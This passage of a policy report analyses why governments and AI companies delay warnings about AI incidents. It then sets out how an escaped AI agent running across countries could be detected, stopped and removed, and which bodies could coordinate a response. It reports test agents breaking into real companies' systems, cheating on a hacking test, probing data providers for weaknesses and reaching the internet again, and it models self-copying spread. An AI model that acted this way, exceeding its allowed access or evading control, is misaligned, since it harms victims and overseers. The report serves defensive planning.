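| Milder bans | 20 | 30% × 90 = 27 | 47 | 40 | Report |
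| Harsher bans | 20 | 30% × 250 = 75 | 95 | 200 | Stay silent |

With the starting figures, the government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 53%, or above 72% with the harsher bans. If discovery is certain, the bans will come whether or not it reports, so even very costly bans give it no reason to hide.

The precedents changed either the chance of discovery or the consequences of reporting. Foreign radiation monitors made discovery almost certain after Chernobyl, and Canadian intelligence helped expose Iran's false denial that it had shot down flight PS752. The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron gave the next country more reason not to report. Aviation's no-blame investigations make reporting less risky for airlines and crews.

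Governments control only part of the economic cost of reporting an emergency. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an estimate that SARS cost the world economy $40 billion, and reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. Many travellers stayed away by choice. Even if a treaty restrained official bans, it could not make tourists return or customers trust an AI model.

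People deciding whether to disclose an emergency may also consider only their own losses. A field epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* recalled a municipality that did not want to officially declare a cholera outbreak because it was a tourist destination. A declaration would have benefited the rest of the country while reducing the town's tourism.

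### Evidence from disease reporting

For *Concealing Disease* (2019), Catherine Worsnop analysed how promptly states reported disease outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found that both inability and unwillingness to report caused delays. She concludes that better surveillance may not be enough unless policy reduces the economic and political harm that states face for reporting.

African governments' incentives to report meningitis changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccines to countries whose reported cases passed a set level.

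*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year, relative to the earlier trend. Once countries had to report to get vaccines, about 6% more countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change. The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall, which shrinks to 3.4% a year after adjusting for measles reporting.

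Reporting fell most among countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of frequent outbreaks. Countries in the belt had less to gain from silence because a claim to have no cases would not have been believable. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard reporting method, which may explain some of the later increase. But better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, and the increase was larger outside it.

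*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) presents an earlier model that includes "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose when they fear an outbreak that no one has confirmed. These sanctions reduce what a country gains by staying silent, but they also punish countries that have nothing to report.

How much a state loses by reporting an outbreak also depends on its ties to powerful countries. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) uses a formal model in which powerful countries choose between sending help and imposing bans. When the affected state is a close political and economic partner, bans would hurt the powerful countries too, so they send more help and impose fewer bans. An isolated state can expect strong bans and little help, so it reports only if it thinks WHO will publish the news anyway. The 2005 International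 Health Regulations allowed WHO to do so without the state's consent.

Ge tested this by counting WHO's published outbreak notices before and after the new regulations. Notices rose for states politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for those distant from China or Russia. WHO writes these notices, so some of the increase could come from its new freedom to publish rather than from governments reporting more honestly. The result is still discouraging for the US-China channel, because each country would expect suspicion and restrictions from the other rather than help, and no AI body has WHO's power to publish a warning over a government's objection.

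### The company's decision

An AI warning can be held back twice, because the company weighs the consequences of sharing it before its government does. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the organisation that shares an incident bears the disadvantages, while everyone who learns from it benefits. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), a developer has even less reason to share if it cannot trust competitors to do the same.

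Disclosing an incident has so far carried modest legal liability. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself. Civil claims are still possible, and a detailed report could help plaintiffs. A report may also show competitors what an unreleased model can do.

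Companies may delay reporting an incident or conceal it because they fear new restrictions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before release. Each incident a company reports gives supporters of such bills another argument. The company's government worries that other countries might ban its companies' models, or that a rival might use the incident to justify its own export controls.

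Fear of a falling share price is another reason to delay or conceal an emergency. American law partly counters this by requiring listed companies to tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings of 328 companies. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This does not prove concealment, since the incidents came from public databases and many had already been in the news. Investors' interests are also a poor guide to what foreign governments need to know. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news media.

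In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July. They announced the incidents separately over the next seven weeks, and Google was last. Fischer and Presta add that Google announced its incident only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. All four had been told at about the same time, so differences in detection cannot explain most of the gap between announcements. The announcement dates do not show when each company privately warned the victims.

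### Three causes of delay

| Cause | Example | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed | OpenAI's first weeks without knowing of the Medicare entry | Monitoring, complete logs and regular searches of old records |
| Slow procedure | The email that waited in Services Australia's public inbox | A staffed contact point, a deadline and permission to send incomplete facts |
| Concealment | Iran's three days of denial over PS752 | More help, a lower cost of reporting, or a greater chance of discovery |

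Detection can fail even when the evidence is available. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's security software linked the early signs of the July intrusion as a single attack, but did not rate the alert as critical or notify the on-call team. Nobody was hiding the intrusion, so a heavier penalty for concealment would not have helped.

Reporting is often slow because staff lack the authority to act on their own. One respondent in the Asia-Pacific study said that staff needed approval from a higher authority before they could write an outbreak report. A duty officer who needed similar approval might understand an AI incident on a Saturday but be unable to warn anyone until Monday.

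Some delays may have more than one motive. OpenAI's silence of at least 29 days about the Medicare entry could reflect ordinary caution, a reluctance to deliver bad news, or both. Motives also affect detection. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a country with little reason to report will not run effective surveillance. An AI company could likewise avoid awkward reports by never searching its logs.

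### Remedies

An incident that leaves no trace outside the laboratory can still be discovered if an employee reports it. If 100 people know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one will is 63%. With ten people it is less than 10%, so a company could reduce the risk of discovery by telling fewer staff.

Whistleblower protection makes people more willing to speak. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later backed down. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) supports a bill that would protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken. A related amendment to a defence bill would also cover contractors,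 which would matter in cases like Irregular's. California's Senate Bill 53 protects only disclosures about catastrophic risks, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. None of these measures would guarantee a warning to another country, because the information would go to American officials, who would then decide whether to share it.

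A legal safe harbour, a promise that authorities will not use a report against its sender, makes reporting less risky. Recent cases may have led companies to expect that their reports will be used against them. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office although it may not have had to, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. When Anthropic told the White House about its models' actions on government websites, officials publicly called the activity "fraudulent". Both responses may have been justified, but other companies will have noticed them.

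A safe harbour could protect the contents of a report made promptly while leaving the conduct behind it open to investigation. Otherwise a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* also suggests anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. That would help other developers learn from an incident, but the victim of an ongoing intrusion needs to know whose agents are on its servers.

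Guaranteed help has the best evidence, because reporting rose clearly after the vaccine scheme. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* describes similar ideas, including compensation for farmers whose animals have to be slaughtered and a proposed global fund for countries that report outbreaks. For AI, help might include a promise from cloud companies to shut down stolen accounts within an hour, and free expert teams that governments can call on. Governments would have to promise this help in advance, since a rival that reports an incident has little reason to expect generosity afterwards.

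Outside monitoring makes discovery more likely even when no one cooperates. The research organisation Transluce searched records from a website-scanning service and found AI agents probing public data providers for weaknesses when ordinary downloads failed. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the probing went back to early March 2026, and that Transluce linked two later cases to the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Transluce searched after the event, and its method could not have caught agents that stayed inside a company's network. A body that wanted to give early warning would need to run such searches continuously.

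Penalties do little to deter concealment when discovery is unlikely. In the worked example, if the government thought it had only a 5% chance of being found out, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make reporting worthwhile. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of Senate Bill 53. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could be enough for the largest companies. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal duty under US federal law to disclose dangerous model behaviour. In October, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A few days later,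 it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

Penalties can also encourage concealment. A company that finds a six-month-old incident in its logs has a reason to stay silent if it expects the same fine for reporting late as for never reporting. The reporting deadline should therefore run from discovery, and the fine for a late but voluntary report should be much smaller than the fine for concealment.

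### When both sides are in danger

In the model so far, a warning helps only the recipient. But some dangers also threaten the sender, which gives even a rival a selfish reason to warn. Suppose the government in the example also faces a 10% chance of losing $500 million because its neighbours, unaware of the outbreak, let the disease spread and return. If a warning would prevent that, the value of reporting rises by $50 million, from $65 million to $115 million, and the government reports despite the bans.

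An AI agent that copies itself could give a government a reason to disclose an emergency. If copies of an American agent were running on Chinese servers, they could attack American companies from there, and only people in China could switch the servers off. Washington would need Beijing's help, so it would have to explain what was happening. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents was based on a similar shared danger.

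In a mathematical model from Chong He's *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic*, a country reports infectious diseases more truthfully when it expects to face the same choice repeatedly than when it faces it once. If a government hides one incident, others may not believe its next warning or offer help.

States have less reason to warn each other about incidents that harm only the other side. If an American AI agent stole data from a Chinese bank and then stopped, warning Beijing would embarrass Washington and do little to protect the United States. Even when both countries are in danger, officials may not recognise it early enough, and the company that holds the evidence bears only a small part of the harm. A first US-China agreement on reporting might therefore start with agents that spread by themselves, because that is where each government most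 needs the other to act, and be backed by reporting duties for companies in both countries.

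## Containing an uncontrolled AI system across borders

Even with a warning, no government has the legal power to stop an AI system everywhere if it is running in several countries, and states have not agreed on a procedure for stopping it together. Somani and colleagues reviewed how prepared governments and developers are for loss of control. They concluded that ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and warned that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and to train staff in when to raise the alarm.

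Suppose an American company's AI agent is running on rented servers in Brazil and Indonesia and breaking into hospital networks. A response would have six steps.

| Step | Who can act | When another state's consent matters | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the event | Developer, or owner of an affected network | Not for their own systems | Monitor agents and keep logs |
| Confirm that an AI system is the cause | Investigators in the affected country | Obtaining evidence held abroad | Compare logs with other companies |
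| Find where it runs | Cloud companies and police | Obtaining customer records held abroad | Search for its accounts and traffic |
| Stop it | Owners of the machines, or governments with a legal power to order it | Switching off or entering machines abroad | Revoke access, halt computing, block traffic |
| Remove it | Owners of the machines | Sending engineers or working remotely | Delete copies, change passwords, repair flaws |
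| Recover | Owners, and regulators in some industries | Lifting measures that several states imposed together | Restart in stages and watch for a return |

### Detecting the event and confirming the cause

A developer or a victim will usually detect the event first. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), applies to loss of control the idea of "indications and warning", which intelligence agencies use to look for signs of an attack before it happens. The World Internet Conference judged that by the end of August 2026, 16 of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring signs of AI risk, but only six had them for registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies.

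When hospital computers start to fail, a government may not know whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent. RAND explored this problem in four exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played members of the National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first round, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

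The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed an AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw that they could not easily do both. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

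Players in all four exercises wanted a back channel to China on uncontrolled AI, set up before any crisis. They thought the US government was poorly able to shut down compromised physical systems and had no plan for doing so. One group added that the AI agents might have compromised the telephone and internet services that officials would need to coordinate a response.

RAND ran these exercises, although serving officials took part. No government appears to have published the results of its own exercise on an uncontrolled AI system. RAND also told players that the agents had already spread worldwide, so the players' view that stopping the agents might be nearly impossible is weak evidence about how a real incident would go.

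In the hospital example, Brazil might have the servers while the logs that identify the model are in California. Brazilian investigators could ask the company directly, but if it refused, they might have to go through American authorities. In the meantime, they could isolate the servers, which would protect the hospitals whatever the cause.

### Finding the system and stopping it

To find the agent, investigators would follow its accounts, payments and network traffic. Formal requests for evidence between governments can take months, but the 24-hour contact points under the cybercrime conventions can ask another country to preserve records in the meantime. A cloud company can usually move faster, because its contract lets it suspend a rule-breaking customer without a court order.

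Which company can stop the agent depends on how it runs. If it reaches the model through the developer's online service, the developer can revoke its access. If a copy of the model is running on rented machines, the cloud company has to stop those machines. Network companies can block traffic between the agent and the hospitals it is targeting, but this leaves the agent running. If the agent uses a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot switch it off, and each company hosting a copy has to act separately.

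Governments have few clear powers to order any of this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, examined 40 AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again. The US Congress has not created such a power, though a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced in July 2026.

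The US government has nevertheless used a law written for another purpose to get AI models withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The speed is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the models itself and was willing to obey. The same order would not have stopped a copy running on someone else's servers in Indonesia.

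Perez also studied whether anyone had stopped AI systems that caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified about 1,400 incidents, and the analysis included 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. The obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means for AI agents and physical harms, and a lack of legal authority for informational, economic and social harms. Many of the incidents were nothing like an emergency, and language models judged what could have happened. If the pattern is right, however, a new legal power to order that agents be stopped would do little unless companies also built the means to comply.

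Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at each place where it can be stopped. The proposal would also give governments emergency powers over the infrastructure agents use and give supervisors access to the evidence that justifies a stop.

People may hesitate to press a stop button even when it works and they clearly have the authority to use it. In February 2026, a man caught his clothing in an escalator at a station near Boston. Perez recounts that people passed the man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press. He died ten days later. A duty officer who could stop a company's entire computing service would have much more reason to hesitate than those passengers.

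### Removing the system and recovering

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding after control has failed, separates "containment", or stopping a system, from "threat neutralization", or getting rid of it. If a government lifts its restrictions after containment alone, the danger may return to almost its original level. People can easily miss something, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it overlooked a related model for four days.

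Removing an AI system from machines in other countries may require the developer's engineers to work on those machines, with the owners' permission and with legal protection like that in the 1986 nuclear assistance convention. Computer emergency response teams could put the right people in touch.

Restarting too early can undo containment, as OpenAI found when agents reached the public internet again a day after its tests resumed. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check that the threat has gone. After the June order, Anthropic trained a filter to block the demonstrated bypass, then restored its models in stages until they were available worldwide again on 1 July.

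Several countries that shut systems down together would also need to agree on when to reconnect. A country that reconnected early could let the agent back into its neighbours' networks. No published procedure covers this.

### Matching the response to the danger

Responders also have to decide how much disruption a threat justifies. Apollo Research's playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature into three degrees, based on how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a deviation. People use "loss of control" for both a rogue test agent and the end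 of humanity, and the scheme helps them understand one another, though its economic estimates are rough and its boundaries are inexact.

Gruetzemacher instead classifies responses by the disruption they cause:

- Class 0 measures affect one data centre at most, and developers may manage them alone.
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of networks, and may need several countries to act.
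- Class 2 measures shut down essential infrastructure such as power. They could harm billions of people and would need the highest political approval.

The rule is to use a response only when the threatened damage is at least comparable to the damage the response would cause. This makes sense for the world as a whole, but the country harmed by a shutdown may not be the one that benefits most from it.

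Suppose closing a large data centre for a week would cost Brazil $2 billion. If it stays open, there is some chance that the agent will cause $50 billion of damage worldwide, including $5 billion in Brazil. Closing it makes sense for the world if that chance is above 4% ($2 billion ÷ $50 billion), but for Brazil alone only if it is above 40% ($2 billion ÷ $5 billion). If other countries had promised to pay $1.5 billion of the cost, Brazil's threshold would fall to 10%. These figures are invented, but a host country that fully believed the warning could still refuse a shutdown request for this reason.

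Reducing the harm from a shutdown would have a similar effect. Gruetzemacher recommends reserves and backups for food, medicine and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people can cope with it.

### Last-resort measures

Some planners have asked what the United States could do alone if an AI system spread around the world and threatened humanity. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that could in theory work worldwide at short notice.

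| Measure | Possible benefit | Cost or danger | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Could disable hardware that the AI system needs | Massive damage to power and other essential services, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Effects on real equipment are very uncertain, and worldwide coverage could take more than 100 explosions |
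| Shutting down the global internet | Could slow the system's spread and coordination | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other services | The internet has many alternative routes, and many of the companies involved are outside the United States |
| Releasing specialised AI to compete with the system or delete it | Would do less damage to infrastructure | People might lose control of the new AI too | The tools are speculative and might be too weak |

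Vermeer concluded that existing measures were unlikely to be reliable or effective, so the priority should be prevention, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. Even shutting down the internet would only hinder the system, and people would then have to coordinate the system's removal without the internet. The nuclear option might be worse than the threat, and the explosions would look like a first strike unless other governments understood their purpose beforehand. The paper left out more limited measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but said these would probably be better whenever responders knew where the system was.

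Vermeer helped write the report on the RAND exercises, and Gruetzemacher peer reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the agreement among these studies that countries should prepare early is less independent than it looks.

For prevention, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that only summarises published health statistics does not need write access to a government server. They expect commercial pressure to weaken these limits over time, so they also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

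### How long responses have taken

This table shows how long each stage took in some of the cases described above. "Warning" means the first warning to the organisation that needed it. The kind of action in the last column differs from case to case, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to warning | Event to warning | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
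| Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | 5 days to confirm the flaw |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 9 days until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | Same day | 9 days | 9 days until OpenAI shut down the last model it found |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 2026 | Not public | Not public | 81 days | None needed |
| Ebola in Guinea, 2013–14 | Not known | Not known | About 3 months | 138 days to WHO's emergency declaration |
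| Lion Air 737 MAX crash, 2018 | Not separately known | Not separately known | 9 days | 126 days until the United States grounded the aircraft |
| Omicron in South Africa, 2021 | Not known | Days | Not known | 1 day until Britain announced a flight ban |

OpenAI's 83-day delay was far longer than the Soviet Union's silence of almost three days about Chernobyl. The Medicare entry was much less dangerous, but nobody at OpenAI knew about it for most of that time, and the company would have been just as unaware of a dangerous one.

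Britain acted within a day on Omicron because it already had the legal power to stop flights and knew which flights to stop. In the AI cases, responders first had to find out what had happened and which machines were involved.

AI agents work much faster than this. OpenAI's agents, for example, took four hours to work out how to cheat on their hacking test. Copying a model can also be quick. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

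Running a copy is harder than making one, because running a large model requires expensive specialised chips. If each copy started one more every day, there would be 16 copies after four days and 512 after nine. If the number doubled every 12 hours, there would be 256 after four days and more than 260,000 after nine. A shortage of suitable machines would stop such growth long before that, and no frontier model is publicly known to have spread this way. Even so, a week's delay in responding might mean contacting dozens of cloud companies in different countries instead of one.

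### What governments can settle beforehand

In the earlier example of an escaped agent in Guangdong, the first reply took about seven and a half days. Suppose instead that countries aimed to identify the developer within six hours, read each warning within one hour and reply within four, for a total of 11 hours. These targets are invented, but no step would require new technology.

Automatic technical alerts could help most with identifying the system's developer. The victim's security system could send the intruder's traces to all major developers without waiting for officials to pass them on, and the developers' systems would check the traces against their own records. The alert would not need to accuse anyone. Developers would need logs good enough to find a match, and there would have to be a rule requiring them to report it.

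Duty officers would read each warning promptly, but they would also need the authority to act on it. A government could let a duty officer order a cloud company to suspend particular accounts for 24 hours, and only a senior official could renew the order. Other states could promise to use the same power at home on request. Brazilian officials, for example, would then give the orders in Brazil, which would avoid most of the sovereignty problem that Gruetzemacher's framework leaves open.

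Drafting messages in advance would make requests for containment easier to judge. Each request should include the facts of the incident, identify the machines, specify the action needed and its duration, and provide evidence that the recipient can check. A request to suspend 12 listed accounts for 24 hours is much easier to agree to than a general request for help with a rogue AI.

Joint exercises would test whether these arrangements work outside office hours. The World Internet Conference's assessment found that only seven of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for notifying others of AI risks across borders, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About 40% had them for emergency response, coordination and recovery at home. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed secret plans, but those would be of little help to foreign duty officers who did not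 know about them. One model is Polaris II, a simulated outbreak involving many countries that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026 to test the flow of information, the movement of staff and coordination across borders.

Some emergency planning exists within countries. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, using loss of control as one of three scenarios. In China, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) traces the emergency guidelines of September 2025 back to a draft from December 2024. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies are also preparing for worst-case scenarios. Managing public anger after a disaster is a different skill from shutting down an agent in another country, so governments should not assume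 that companies have practised both.

### Whether automatic responses could make a crisis worse

Faster responses leave less time to notice mistakes. An automatic system might have passed on the false missile report that Stanislav Petrov held back in 1983. If an American network automatically cut off traffic from China after detecting a suspected AI agent, Chinese officials might think a cyberattack had begun. If China had a similar system, it might cut off American traffic in return, and each side's defence would then look to the other like further proof of an attack.

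Gruetzemacher's framework recommends automatic measures only for some incidents. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, it recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that are easy to reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after sharp falls, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings become unsafe. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, people should authorise each stronger measure and keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. Shutting down a country's essential infrastructure should almost never be automatic, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

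This distinction is useful, but responders may not know in the first hour whether they are dealing with an accident or resistance. It may be safer to distinguish actions by whether they affect another country's systems. A company can automatically stop its own agents, and a cloud provider can automatically suspend a suspicious account, without affecting another state's systems. Alerts can also cross borders automatically, as long as the recipient is only expected to look into them. A person should decide on any action that interrupts another country's services, and responders should explain to that country at the same time why they are taking the action and when they expect it to end.

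Automatic stops would also need domestic limits. In June 2026, Anthropic's users lost access to two models for up to 19 days although, according to the company, nobody had shown any harm. If a company expected every false alarm to be that disruptive, it would have a reason to make its alarms less sensitive. Short stops that expire automatically would reduce that incentive.

### Whether an uncontrolled system would be hard to stop

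Sceptics can point out that an AI system needs electricity, chips and a network, all of which people own. The events of 2026 give them some support, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each stopped the agents on their own systems. Some researchers are also hopeful about defending against much more capable systems. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper predicting that "practical safeguards" would protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligent system. The post adds that such defences would work against people who misuse AI, including models that anyone can download.

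Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions would still happen, and one would eventually occur in a system with enough access to cause a disaster. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely this is or when it might happen. The successes of 2026 do not show whether they are right, because the agents ran on their developer's machines and were pursuing a test score, and neither company had to remove copies from servers in several countries.

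The sceptics' case is strongest in the first hours, when a system runs in one place and one company can turn it off. It weakens as the system spreads to more machines, so both sides have reason to want early detection. Most of the preparations would be useful even if the sceptics are right. Criminals already break into hospital networks through rented servers abroad, and stopping them requires the same logs, duty officers and cooperation from cloud companies.

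## Who could run a global warning and response system

If an AI agent escapes and is running in several countries, their duty officers must be able to reach one another to stop it. Somebody has to keep the officers' contact details, check warnings and bring the affected governments together, but no organisation does this for AI. Several existing bodies could do part of it, although the United States and China disagree about how much authority any global body should have.

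### What the job requires

The systems for nuclear accidents, disease and cyberattacks suggest six requirements:

- A desk with somebody on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes about five employees, allowing for leave and illness.
- Technical staff who can judge a report, for example by telling an escaped agent from an ordinary criminal break-in.
- The trust of both Washington and Beijing, since American and Chinese companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models.
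- The right to use unofficial reports and to ask a government about them, as WHO can.
- Confidentiality, so that a company's logs or a working attack method do not reach every member.
- Some power to convene a response, such as calling the affected governments and companies to a meeting within hours.

Setting up and staffing the desk mainly requires money. The other requirements depend on governments' consent, and two of them conflict, because a body that asks governments about rumours will annoy them. It would probably have to question Washington and Beijing most often.

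### Washington and Beijing on global rules

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping spoke about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" it.

News outlets differ on one word of the speech. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, quote him as opposing "robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* has "globalist regulation". The first wording would also cover strict national laws,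 while the second targets international rules. Neither rules out a duty to warn about accidents, but the White House might see a global warning desk as the first step towards a global regulator.

When Xi met Trump later that day, he asked for coordination on AI's safety risks, Xinhua reported. In China's account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Officials could use the plan to give the incident channel staff and deadlines.

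China also wants rules that cover more than the two countries, and in July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The United States has accepted commitments to China but rejected global ones, while China is pursuing both. A body that only passed on warnings would be more likely to win US support than one that also set safety standards.

### The candidates

| Candidate | What it does now | Members | Status in early December 2026 |
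|---|---|---|---|
| New agency on the IAEA model | Does not exist | None | No government appears to have published a draft treaty |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The panel assesses research, and governments discuss policy in the dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; the dialogue is open to all UN members | The dialogue held its first session in July |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Joint work on testing models | Ten at its launch in 2024, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China | Renamed in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator |
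| OECD incident work | Definitions, a reporting form and a public monitor | 38 states, not including China | In use, but voluntary |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Telecoms standards, radio frequencies and help for developing countries | 194 states, including the United States and China | No mandate to handle AI incidents |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Plans to promote training, technical cooperation and common standards | 38 signatories, not including the United States | Not yet fully operational |
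| Linked bilateral centres | Nuclear centres exchange notices; the US-China AI channel exists on paper | Two governments per line | No published procedures for AI |

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. A treaty could give a new agency every right in the list of requirements. But a warning system does not need inspectors, and neither leading AI power would readily accept them, so governments could copy only the IAEA's emergency centre.

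The UN bodies have broad membership but cannot act quickly. The dialogue meets once a year, and the panel's members are scientists with other jobs. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, notes that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding law. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China supports a UN role, as do Jon Truby and the World Internet Conference's experts, whose proposals go well beyond the current mandates. The panel would be better suited to slower work, such as reviewing past warnings and advising on which events should trigger new ones.

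The network of institutes has the most relevant technical staff, because some of its members test frontier models before release. Just Security's proposal would set deadlines for the network to share data and bring in China's institute. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, signed by Chinese and Western scientists, similarly calls for national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires". China's absence from the network is one obstacle. The American institute has also published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Beijing might not want to send it a frank report about a Chinese failure.

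The OECD's news-based monitor is better suited to recording incidents than to issuing warnings. The European Commission wants to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework, which is the closest thing to official backing for a wider OECD role.

Few people suggest the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for this role, but the United States and China both belong to it, and citizens of both have led it. Houlin Zhao of China was secretary-general until the end of 2022, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded him. The ITU's constitution also requires a state that suspends international telecommunications to notify the other members immediately through the secretary-general. This rule might already apply if Brazil, for example, blocked foreign traffic to isolate an AI agent.

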